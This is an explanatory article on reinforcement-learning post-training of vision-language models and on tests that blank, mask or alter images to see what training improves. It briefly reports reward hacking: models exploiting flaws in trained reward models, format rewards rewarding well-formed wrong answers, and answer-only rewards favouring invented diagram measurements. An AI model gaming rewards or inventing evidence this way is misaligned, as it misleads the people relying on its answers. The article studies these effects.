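# What reinforcement learning post-training teaches vision-language models, and how to probe it

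## What is reinforcement learning post-training of a vision-language model, and what does it reward?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. Developers build one in two broad phases. Pre-training fits the model to a very large body of text and images. Post-training then adjusts it towards particular behaviour, such as following instructions or solving problems step by step.

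Reinforcement learning is one post-training method. The model attempts the same question several times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the attempts that got the right answer more likely. Since early 2025, researchers have widely applied this method to questions about images, especially mathematics problems with diagrams.

### One geometry question on its way through the model

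*Inter-GPS* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced Geometry3K, a collection of 3,002 problems from high-school textbooks. One problem asks for the perimeter of a parallelogram JKLM. Only the diagram gives lengths: 7.2 cm and 4 cm on two neighbouring sides, and 6 cm on a line from J perpendicular to the base. The options are 11.2, 22.4, 24 and 44.8, and the right answer is 2 × (7.2 + 4) = 22.4. The 6 cm line is the height, which isn't needed for the perimeter. Multiplying it by the base gives the area, 24, which is one of the wrong options.

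The usual subject of experiments in this field is Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba with 3, 7 or 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, describe three parts: a vision encoder, a projector (they call it a merger) and a language model. The diagram passes through them in this order:

1. The software resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels.
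2. The vision encoder cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers. Its 32 layers let patches exchange information, mostly with near neighbours.
3. The projector joins each block of four adjacent patches and passes the result through a small two-layer network. What comes out is a visual token, a list of numbers exactly as long as the lists that the language model uses for pieces of text: 2,048 numbers in the 3-billion model, 3,584 in the 7-billion one.

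A diagram of 448 by 280 pixels thus becomes 640 patches and then 160 visual tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes these tokens as entering the language model's context like those of any other input. The language model never works on pixels, so it can use the label "7.2" only to the extent that those 160 tokens encode it. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the successor model keeps this design but also feeds features from several layers of the encoder into matching layers of the language model.

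The language model now writes its response one token at a time. Each new token depends on the visual tokens, the question and everything the model has written so far. A reasoning model begins its response with a chain of thought. Here it might write that opposite sides are equal, then give the two lengths and their sum. It puts the final answer in a marked place at the end, and a program extracts that answer and compares it with 22.4.

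### Imitation, preference and checked answers

Post-training methods differ in what they need from outside and in whose text they reinforce.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied solutions. Each example contains a question, a diagram and a complete written solution, and training raises the probability of each successive token of that solution. The method does not compare better and worse responses. The overview of training methods in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on text-only mathematics models, gives every supplied example the same weight of 1.

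Preference training works from pairs of responses. The older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, takes a question $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

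$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, so $s(y)$ is positive when training has made a response more likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. Someone must first judge which of the two responses is better, and the loss then falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

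Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a final answer that a program can check, not written solutions or judgements. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for the last stage of an open recipe that runs supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its largest text-only model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 63.4 after supervised fine-tuning, 59.9 after DPO and 67.3 after RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers, it scored 30.4, 49.8 and 51.4 after the same stages. DPO therefore produced most of the gain in chat but lowered the mathematics score, which RLVR then raised above its level after supervised fine-tuning.

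How accurately the training text describes an image depends on who wrote it. In supervised fine-tuning, a written solution describes the diagram as accurately as its author did. RLVR reinforces whatever the model itself wrote before reaching a correct answer, whether or not it described the diagram accurately.

### Cold start, then reinforcement learning

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a text-only model, R1-Zero, with RLVR straight after pre-training, skipping supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the company added a "cold start" before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

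In a post on their R1-V project, Chen, Li and colleagues extended RLVR to vision-language models without a cold start, using tasks such as counting and geometry. Adding a cold start before RL has since become the norm, and *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) calls this two-stage version the dominant recipe.

One reason to want a cold start is that reinforcement learning seems to elicit less deliberation on images than on text. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) found that their models rarely developed longer chains of thought or spontaneous self-correction. Instead of using a cold start, they added a prompt to rethink at the end of some of the model's responses during training.

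If a model had a cold start before reinforcement learning, comparing the original model with the finished one shows only the combined effect of the two kinds of training. Separating their effects requires also testing the model after the cold start, before reinforcement learning begins. Many controlled experiments avoid this problem by starting reinforcement learning directly from the released Qwen2.5-VL, which has already had instruction training.

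### How GRPO turns answers into updates

The algorithm in nearly all of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath*. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ responses, called rollouts. Each rollout $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because GRPO uses the group average as the baseline, it does not need a second network to estimate the expected reward for each question. The original version of GRPO took its rewards from a trained reward model. RLVR replaces the reward model with a rule. DeepSeek-AI avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen the model being trained exploit their flaws during large-scale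 training.

Gengwei Zhang, Jie Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, write out the objective for a model with image input. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(r_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(r_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad r_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_t,x_v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x_t,x_v)}.$$

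Here $x_t$ is the text prompt, $x_v$ are the visual tokens, and $y_i$ is a rollout. The ratio $r_i$ is the rollout's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. *DeepSeekMath* similarly computes a ratio for each token and averages over the response. Training pushes $r_i$ above 1 when the advantage is positive and below 1 when it is negative.

The clip and the minimum limit how far one batch can move the model. With $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, once a good rollout is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely does not improve the objective. The same is true of making a bad rollout less likely once it has dropped to 0.8 times its old probability. If an update moves a rollout's probability in the wrong direction, the clip does not apply and the full correction remains.

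The last term penalizes the model for drifting from its frozen starting version. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$.

The image appears in this formula only as a condition on the probabilities, and the advantage has no term for the image.

### A group of five

Suppose the model produces five rollouts for the parallelogram and only one ends in the correct answer, 22.4. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and each of the others has (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. Other groups of five work out as follows.

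| Correct rollouts out of five | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when few other samples for the same question are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that hard questions can therefore provide a strong training signal. When the samples for a question are all right or all wrong, they provide no signal. Wang and colleagues observed this loss of signal in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, where the share of questions with any non-zero advantage fell from about 40% at the start to below 20% after 256 update steps.

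Suppose the one correct rollout was a lucky guess, in which the model misread or ignored the diagram and picked 22.4 from the four options. Its advantage is still +2, the same as if it had read the two sides carefully. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the chance that a group of five guesses includes at least one right and one wrong answer is 1 − 0.25⁵ − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Each such group would produce an update.

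The effect of lucky guesses averages out over many questions, because a random pick is no more likely to be right the next time. But training reinforces any habit that makes correct answers more frequent, whether that is reading the labels accurately, doing algebra reliably, or guessing well which option a textbook author would have made the correct one.

In the standard form of GRPO, every token of a response also receives the same advantage, so a false sentence in the middle of a successful chain of thought gets the same +2 as the true ones around it. *DeepSeekMath* tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better on text problems but requires a model that can judge steps. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained and rewarded only the correctness of the answer and the format of the response.

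The format reward can reinforce a well-formed wrong answer as strongly as a correct one. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives half a point for a correct answer and half for putting exactly one answer in the marked place. If all five rollouts are well formed and one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and the advantages are again +2 and −0.5. If all five are wrong and only one is well formed, the rewards are 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, but the advantages are the same. The advantages therefore don't distinguish learning to solve the problem from learning where to write the answer. Part of an early rise in accuracy can come from the model learning to write answers that the checker can parse.

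### Hallucination is not the same as a wrong answer

A hallucination is content in a response that the image does not support. As Gengwei Zhang and colleagues point out, researchers often infer hallucination from a drop in accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure of hallucination, as three easily confused cases of the parallelogram example show.

A wrong answer does not always contain a hallucination. The model may report 7.2 and 4 correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake. It may also misdescribe the image by taking the 6 cm height for a side, and answer 20. Both responses earn a reward of 0.

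A model can reach the right answer from a false description of the image. If its chain of thought swaps two side labels, putting the 7.2 on side JK and the 4 on side KL, the perimeter is still 22.4 and the reward is still 1. This case matters most for training because the update strengthens the false description along with the rest of the response. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues make the general point that hallucinated reasoning sometimes reaches the correct answer by coincidence or through a bias in the model, and that a reward based only on the final answer then reinforces it.

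In the third case, the model describes an image it never received. If a blank canvas replaces the diagram, the model may still write that the figure shows sides of 8 and 3.2, which also happen to give 22.4. An answer-only reward gives 0 to an accurate response that no diagram is visible, but sometimes gives 1 to a response with invented measurements. Training on such inputs therefore favours inventing measurements over saying that the diagram is missing.

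### The data sets that recur

Geometry3K has 2,101 problems for training, 300 for validation and 601 for testing. It was designed to require the diagrams. Reportedly, fewer than 1% of its problems are solvable without them, compared with 80.5% in GEOS, an older and much smaller collection. "Solvable" here means that the text contains enough information to derive the answer, so guessing among the four options would still score above 1%. Crowd workers with at least a high-school degree answered 56.9% of problems correctly, and graduates in science or engineering answered 90.9% correctly.

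ViRL39K is a broader training set. Wang and colleagues built it for VL-Rethinker from public collections and the web, keeping only questions with objectively checkable answers, 38,870 in total. CLEVR, from 2017, tests elementary visual reasoning and contains no textbook mathematics, so it is useful for checking whether a finding depends on geometry.

The other names are benchmarks, used only for testing. MathVista mixes mathematics with questions about charts, tables and natural images. MathVision draws its problems from real mathematics competitions and is the hardest of the group for small models. MathVerse was built to measure how much models rely on the diagram. Renrui Zhang, Dongzhi Jiang and colleagues (2024) had annotators write each of its 2,612 problems in six versions. The text-dominant version spells out everything, including what the diagram plainly shows. The next versions remove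 descriptions, then properties such as parallel lines, or move measurements from the text into the image, and the fifth puts the entire problem in the image. The sixth keeps the full text and drops the diagram. Some models of that time did better without the diagram. Qwen-VL-Max, an earlier Alibaba model, gained about five percentage points.

### Seeing, reasoning or guessing

A model's score on such a benchmark can rise after reinforcement learning for at least three reasons. With the parallelogram, the model might have become better at telling the sides from the height. It might misread the diagram just as often as before but make fewer mistakes once it has the right lengths. Or it might have become better at guessing. Of the options 11.2, 22.4, 24 and 44.8, only 22.4 has both its half and its double on the list. Half and double the correct answer are typical wrong options in a textbook,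 so a model could guess 22.4 without looking at the diagram.

Early results from text-only models hint that reinforcement learning may add less new ability than the scores suggest. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples, but not the chance that at least one sample was correct. The model had become more consistent at giving correct answers it could already produce. It is harder to say whether the same holds for vision-language models, because the answers they can produce depend on perception as well as reasoning.

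Li and colleagues argue that benchmark accuracy alone cannot distinguish between better vision, better reasoning and a better link between the two. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, scores improved even when training included no visual information. The outcome reward for a correct answer is the same whichever of the three produced it, so finding out which one a training run has improved requires experiments that alter the image or the text.

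## How are tests that corrupt the image or the text designed?

A corruption test removes, replaces or falsifies one part of a question, keeps the rest, and measures how the answers change. Researchers apply these corruptions to test questions to find out what a trained model uses when it answers, or to the training questions used in reinforcement learning to find out what the model needed in order to improve. All of these designs rest on assumptions, for instance that a blank image only removes information.

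### Removing or replacing the image

The most common corruption replaces the image with a uniform canvas. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues call this blank image replacement, Ye and colleagues use a gray canvas, and Li and colleagues use a black image the same size as the original. A canvas of the same size produces the same number of visual tokens, so the prompt loses its visual content but keeps its length and form. In the parallelogram problem, the model would have no lengths, so it could answer correctly only by guessing or by remembering a similar problem. If the text states every length, the model can also calculate the answer, so blanking the image is a weak test of vision.

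Another option is to send no image at all, which can change the model's behaviour compared with sending a blank one. On questions about points in a coordinate plot, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model in the study by Ye and colleagues answered 0 to every question that came with a gray canvas. It refused to answer only when the prompt had no image.

*MIRAGE* (2026) uses the no-image test to clean up benchmarks. Its procedure, B-Clean, runs every candidate model on the benchmark without images and deletes each question that at least one model answers correctly. The models are then compared, with images, on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model on the deleted questions, and on the benchmark's training set if there is one, then deletes any questions that model can answer. The procedure deletes questions that models answer by lucky guesses as well as those they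 answer through real shortcuts. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. The cleaned benchmark therefore shrinks as more models enter the comparison, and its contents depend on which models they are.

Gengwei Zhang and colleagues also replace each image with one drawn at random from the same data set. The parallelogram question might then be paired with a circle of radius 5. A model that reads diagrams carefully may do worse with a random image than with a blank one, because the labels in the wrong diagram can mislead it. Training with random images tests whether the model can improve when the images don't match the questions.

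### Changing the text

Textual information removal keeps the image and deletes the words. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues use matching rules to remove the stated conditions and the question. When the rules fail, the researchers delete all the text and leave only a template such as "answer the question step by step". For the parallelogram, the model's input would still include the lengths 7.2, 4 and 6, but not whether to find the perimeter or the area.

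Some problems remain solvable from the image alone when the text is removed, because many geometry diagrams print the given values and often mark the unknown with an arrow or a question mark. A model that can read diagrams should therefore get more legitimate practice from images without text than from text with blank or random images.

Some tests replace the image with a caption, which conveys some of the visual information in words. Ye and colleagues use question-blind captions, written by a model that sees the image but not the question. A model given the question could put the answer in the caption. If the tested model does as well with the caption as with the image, the caption contains enough of what it needs. If it does worse, the caption may have left out the relevant detail, or the model may use written descriptions less well than images. Li and colleagues pair the description with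 a black image so that the prompt still contains an image.

Misleading-caption tests leave the image intact and add text that contradicts it. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) pick a wrong answer option at random and generate a caption that strongly suggests it. One caption misstates which side of an object faces the camera. The correct answer is still visible in the image, so a drop in accuracy means the model gave the text too much weight. A second version adds a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong".

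Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to the model's own reasoning. In Wrong-Think, they begin the chain of thought with a false statement and let the model continue. In some runs, they add the words "but I think" after the statement to invite a correction. In Stop-Think, they fill the chain of thought with an empty phrase so that the model answers immediately.

Extra text could change a model's accuracy even if it were not misleading, so the tests also include captions and opening thoughts that contain the correct answer. Another control adds "I'm not sure" as an option, to check whether models fail only because they have to choose. A second language model judges whether the conclusion of the chain of thought matches the final answer, because a model may accept an inserted false statement in its reasoning and still pick the right option.

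### Hiding only the evidence

Blanking the whole image produces an input unlike anything the model normally receives, and it can't show which part of the image mattered. Masking hides only the region that contains the evidence, such as the label "7.2" in the parallelogram. That region is hard to find automatically in thousands of images. Three recent papers, all of which use masks to build training signals, find it in different ways.

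Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, start from a measure of how much the image helps the model predict a correct response. Let $\ell(o;q,I)$ be the average log-probability of the tokens of response $o$, given question $q$ and image $I$, and let $I_\emptyset$ be a blank image. Their score is

$$s=\frac{\ell(o;q,I)-\ell(o;q,I_\emptyset)}{-\ell(o;q,I_\emptyset)+\eta},$$

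where $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.5 with the diagram and −1.0 with a blank image. The score is then 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. If the diagram only raises the average from −1.0 to −0.9, the score is 0.1. The researchers next calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel, add up the absolute sensitivities within each patch of the image, and turn the most influential patches black.

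*Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) instead uses attention, the weight the model gives each visual token as it writes. The method blacks out the image regions that a response attended to and measures how much less likely that response's reasoning becomes. Two responses with the same final answer get different masks, and the probability drops more for the one whose reasoning depended more on its hidden regions.

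Masks can disturb a model wherever they are placed. *Evidence-RL* (2026) controls for this by also masking several regions of equal size that should not matter. In the parallelogram problem, one mask would cover "7.2" and the others equally large empty patches of paper. If the answer loses more support from the first mask than from the others, the damage comes from the missing evidence and not from masking itself. The method replaces the visual tokens of a masked region with the average of neighbouring tokens instead of using a black rectangle.

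Gradients and attention show what the model relies on, which may not be what the question requires. If a model's answer depends on the 6 cm height and not on the label "7.2", a mask based on gradients or attention may cover the height instead of the label.

### Changing one fact: counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair tests a model without removing information. It consists of two complete, ordinary images with the same question, and the images differ in one fact that changes the correct answer.

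Ye and colleagues generate such pairs with a program that places labelled points in a coordinate plot. One scene has eight points, and the question is: "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the twin image, only K8 has moved, to (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6.

A model solves the pair only if it gets both images right. Let $C_{j,a}$ be 1 if the model answers the first image of pair $j$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $C_{j,b}$ be the same for the second image. Over $N$ pairs,

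$$\text{pair accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}.$$

Consider a predictor that ignores the image and always gives the same output for the same text. The two prompts about K8 contain identical text, so it gives one answer, $u$, to both. If $u$ is −1, it is right on the first image and wrong on the second, and the product is 1 × 0. If $u$ is 6, the product is 0 × 1. Any other answer gives 0 × 0. In general, let $\mathcal{A}_{j,a}$ and $\mathcal{A}_{j,b}$ be the sets of answers that the checker accepts for the two images. They have no member in common, so

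$$C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}=\mathbf{1}\{u\in\mathcal{A}_{j,a}\cap\mathcal{A}_{j,b}\}=0$$

for every pair, and the pair accuracy is exactly zero. Scoring the images one at a time would not give this guarantee. A predictor that always answered −1 would get half marks on the K8 pair without looking.

The proof assumes a deterministic predictor. A predictor that ignores the image but samples its answers could still solve the pair by outputting −1 the first time and 6 the second. It has the same probability $p$ of outputting −1 and $q$ of outputting 6 both times, so it solves the pair with probability $pq$. Since $p+q$ cannot exceed 1, this is at most 1/4. Guessing uniformly among the 14 coordinates that can occur in these scenes would solve the pair with probability 1/196.

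Pair accuracy is also stricter than ordinary accuracy for models that use the image. A model that is right on 80% of images, with independent errors, is right on both images in only 64% of pairs, so the two scores are not comparable.

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to a wider range of questions. Of its 687 pairs, 515 are rendered by a program from templates. The other 172 start from MathVision problems, which an image generator edits, for example by changing a weight from 8 kg to 4 kg. The edits change the number of objects, a visible property such as a printed value, a position, or a rule such as the axis of a mirror. They should change as few pixels as possible, so that nothing else can explain a changed response, but still clearly change the correct answer.

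Pair accuracy does not show how a model failed. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a collapse rate. Among the pairs where the model gets at least one image right, it is the share where the model gives the same non-empty answer to both:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\#\{\text{at least one right, same answer to both}\}}{\#\{\text{at least one right}\}}.$$

Suppose a model is tested on 100 pairs of images and gets both images right in 40 of them. In 30 pairs it gets one image right and repeats that answer for the other, in 20 it gets one right and gives a different wrong answer for the other, and in 10 it gets both wrong. Its pair accuracy is 40%. Its collapse rate is 33%, because it repeated its answer in 30 of the 90 pairs where it got at least one image right. The deterministic predictor that ignores the image has a pair accuracy of 0% and, if it gets any image right, a collapse rate of 100%. In the main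 test, the model sees the two images in separate conversations. In a second version, it sees the edited image in the same conversation after answering the first, which tests whether it sticks to its earlier answer.

A model could also pass some pairs by reacting to any change. Ye and colleagues guard against this with equal numbers of three types of pair. In target-stable pairs, such as the K8 scene, the lowest point moves but remains the lowest. In target-switch pairs, a different point becomes the lowest. Invariance pairs change the image but not the answer, so the model must give the same answer twice. The zero-score proof does not cover invariance pairs, so the researchers directly measure accuracy without the image on those pairs.

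### Three ways to ask about K8

To answer the K8 question, the model must work out which point is lowest, locate it in the plot and read its position on the horizontal axis. Ye and colleagues separate these steps by varying how much the prompt reveals about the target. The answer in every row but the last is −1 for the first image and 6 for its twin.

| Task | What the model is given | What it still has to do |
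|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | The name K8 and an arrow pointing to it | Read the x-coordinate |
| Find-and-bind | The name K8 | Find the label, then read the x-coordinate |
| Discovery | Only "the point with the smallest y-coordinate" | Work out which point is meant, find it, then read the x-coordinate |
| Identification probe | The same description, with a request for the label | Work out which point is meant |

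If a model fails at discovery but succeeds at find-and-bind, it can read the plot but has trouble choosing the point. If it fails at find-and-bind but succeeds at cued readout, it has trouble locating a named label. The levels are ranked by how much help the prompt gives, which does not guarantee that every model will do worst on discovery.

Ye and colleagues therefore set five conditions that a group of scenes must meet before training begins:

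- The untrained model's discovery accuracy lies between 20% and 80%, so there is room to improve and something to build on.
- Discovery accuracy is at least five percentage points below both of the easier tasks.
- Without the image, accuracy on discovery and on the identification probe is exactly zero.
- With only a question-blind caption, accuracy is at most half of what it is with the image.
- Simple classifiers cannot tell the two twins apart from file size, image statistics or similar traces of how the program drew them.

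The caption condition was the hardest to meet. On the eight-point scenes in a new set, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% with the image and 57.0% with only the caption, because a caption can list all eight points and their coordinates. On the 20-point scenes, it scored 42.5% with the image and 13.0% with only the caption. Only the 20-point scenes in that set met all five conditions.

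### Crossing training with testing

Researchers can corrupt the training questions, the test questions or both. Gengwei Zhang and colleagues combine these options into eight settings. They train one model normally and one with each corruption, then measure accuracy on the questions used in training and on new ones.

| Setting | Training | Questions at test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
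| S1 | Normal | Training set, intact | How well has the model learned the questions it practised on? |
| S2 | Normal | Test set, intact | Does the improvement carry over to new questions? |
| S3 | Normal | Training set, corrupted | How many practised questions can it answer once the information is gone? |
| S4 | Normal | Test set, corrupted | How often can it guess or infer the answer to a new question? |
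| S5 | Corrupted | Training set, intact | Does it do better on the practised questions when the information returns? |
| S6 | Corrupted | Test set, intact | Did training without the information improve ordinary performance? |
| S7 | Corrupted | Training set, corrupted | Did it learn to answer the corrupted questions, perhaps by memorising them? |
| S8 | Corrupted | Test set, corrupted | Did it learn a way of guessing that works on new questions? |

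Comparing cells gives the most informative results. If S6 is well above the untrained model's accuracy, the model learned something useful without the missing information. The closer S6 is to S2, the more of the normal gain this learning accounts for. A high S7 with a low S8 would suggest that the model memorised answers. If S8 exceeded S4, training on corrupted inputs would have made the model better at guessing than normal training does.

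Ye and colleagues build a similar grid with four kinds of input: the real image, a caption, no image and a gray canvas. They train one model on each kind and test every model on all four.

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether a model needs images, depending on whether they corrupt the images during training or at test. Imagine a model that practises geometry with blank images and gets better at algebra. When it is tested with real diagrams, it reads the lengths as well as before and makes fewer mistakes with them. Its accuracy collapses if the test images are blanked, because it uses them to answer, even though it improved without them. Blanking the test images can only establish that a model depends on them when it answers. To find out whether the model learned anything from images, researchers have to withhold them during training and restore them for the test.

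### How much of a gain came from the images?

Two measures compare blind training with normal training. Let $a_c$ be the accuracy, with real images at test, of a model trained under condition $c$, and let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the untrained model. The gain is $g_c=a_c-a_0$. Ye and colleagues define the recovery share of a condition as

$$\text{recovery share}=\frac{g_c}{g_{\text{REAL}}},$$

where REAL stands for training with the real images. They define the visually attributable gain as

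$$\tau_{\text{vis}}=g_{\text{REAL}}-g_{\text{GRAY}}=a_{\text{REAL}}-a_{\text{GRAY}}.$$

GRAY means training with gray canvases. The untrained model's accuracy cancels out, so $\tau_{\text{vis}}$ is the difference in accuracy between the two trained models after the same number of steps.

Suppose the untrained model scores 40%, training with real images brings it to 60%, and blind training brings it to 50%. The recovery share is 10 / 20, or 0.5, and the visually attributable gain is 10 percentage points. If the two trained models had scored 44% and 42%, the share would still be 0.5, but the attributable gain would be only 2 points. A share computed from small gains is also unstable, because a one-point change in either trained model's score changes it a lot. The share can be negative if blind training does harm, or above 1 if blind training works better than normal training.

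We can't tell from a high recovery share what the model learned without seeing the images. To test whether better-formatted answers explain the high share, Ye and colleagues repeat the calculation using only the questions where the checker could already extract an answer from the untrained model's output.

Test-time dependence, a separate quantity, is a model's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. The researchers also measure this difference for each question before any training, and call it the question's visual necessity. They sample 16 responses with the image and 16 without, and subtract the second success rate from the first. A question that the model gets right 12 times with the image and 4 times without has a visual necessity of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

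### Subtracting the score of a pure guess

To compare benchmarks, researchers often divide accuracy without the image by accuracy with it. The ratio is misleading for multiple-choice questions, because guessing raises both numbers. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the chance level $c$ first:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}.$$

The chance level is $1/k$ for a question with $k$ options and 0 for a free-form question, and $c$ is the average chance level over all questions. The result, chance-corrected blind retention, is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model keeps without the image.

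The researchers applied it to the untrained 3-billion model on BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark of perception tasks, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse.

| | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.377 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 0.465 | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

After correcting for guessing, performance on BLINK depends more on the image than performance on MathVerse does, although by the raw ratio both benchmarks seem to need it equally little. Many BLINK questions have only two or three options, so guessing alone would score 0.377. The model beats that by 0.032 without images and by 0.116 with them. On MathVerse, it beats chance by 0.134 without images and by 0.205 with them. When the images are removed, the model therefore keeps about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on BLINK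 and about two thirds on MathVerse. The 95% intervals, 0.09 to 0.45 and 0.57 to 0.74, do not overlap.

The correction depends heavily on the chosen chance level. HallusionBench, a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading images, asks yes-or-no questions. Retention is 0.79 if its answers are treated as free-form, with a chance level of 0, but −0.26 with a chance level of 0.5, because the model scores slightly below 0.5 without images. The ratio is also uninformative when a model barely beats chance with the image. On multiple-choice questions from ViRL39K, another open model, InternVL3-9B, scored only 0.026 above chance, and its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5.

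### Separate scores for vision, reasoning and the link between them

Li and colleagues use combinations of inputs to score three abilities separately. Let $f$ be the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. The inputs are the real image $i$, a black image $b$, a text description $d$ of the real image and the prompt $p$. Over $N$ questions,

$$M_{\text{vis}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(i_n,p_n)=y_n\ \text{and}\ f(b_n,p_n)\neq y_n\big],$$

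$$M_{\text{v2r}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(i_n,p_n)=y_n\ \text{and}\ f(b_n,d_n,p_n)=y_n\big],$$

$$M_{\text{rea}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p_n)=y_n\big].$$

The vision score, $M_{\text{vis}}$, counts questions that the model answers correctly with the image but incorrectly when a black image replaces it. The score for vision-to-reasoning alignment, $M_{\text{v2r}}$, counts questions that the model answers correctly both from the image and from a description of it, because a model that connects vision to reasoning well should reach the same answer from either. The reasoning score, $M_{\text{rea}}$, is ordinary accuracy on text-only problems.

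The vision score can fall without any loss of visual ability. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the image, and 20 of those 60 also with a black image, so its vision score is 40%. If training makes it better at guessing, and it now gets 30 of the same 60 right with a black image, the score drops to 30%, although it still answers 60 correctly with the image. Guessing can instead raise the alignment score, because a question that the model can guess from the prompt alone is likely to be answered correctly under both inputs and count as a success. A poor description can also lower the alignment score without any fault in the model.

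The vision score comes from the general visual questions in MathVista, the alignment score from its mathematical ones, and the reasoning score from MATH-500, a set of 500 text-only competition problems. Because the questions differ, a model that scores 40% on vision and 60% on reasoning is not necessarily better at reasoning than at seeing. Each score is useful for tracking one ability from the original model through the cold start to the end of reinforcement learning.

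## Can a model get better at visual questions by training without the images?

A model can improve without seeing the images in training, at least on the usual visual mathematics benchmarks. Three research groups trained vision-language models on blank images and tested them with real ones. The models improved, often by at least half as much as models trained normally. The exception is a set of coordinate scenes that Ye and colleagues built so that the text contains no clues to the answer. On those scenes, training with blank images produced almost none of the gain that normal training did.

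### An earlier sign in preference training

A similar result appeared in 2024 with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small open vision-language model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 pairs of responses to questions about images, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a hallucination test in which GPT-4 grades answers from zero to six. If anything, the version trained without images scored slightly higher.

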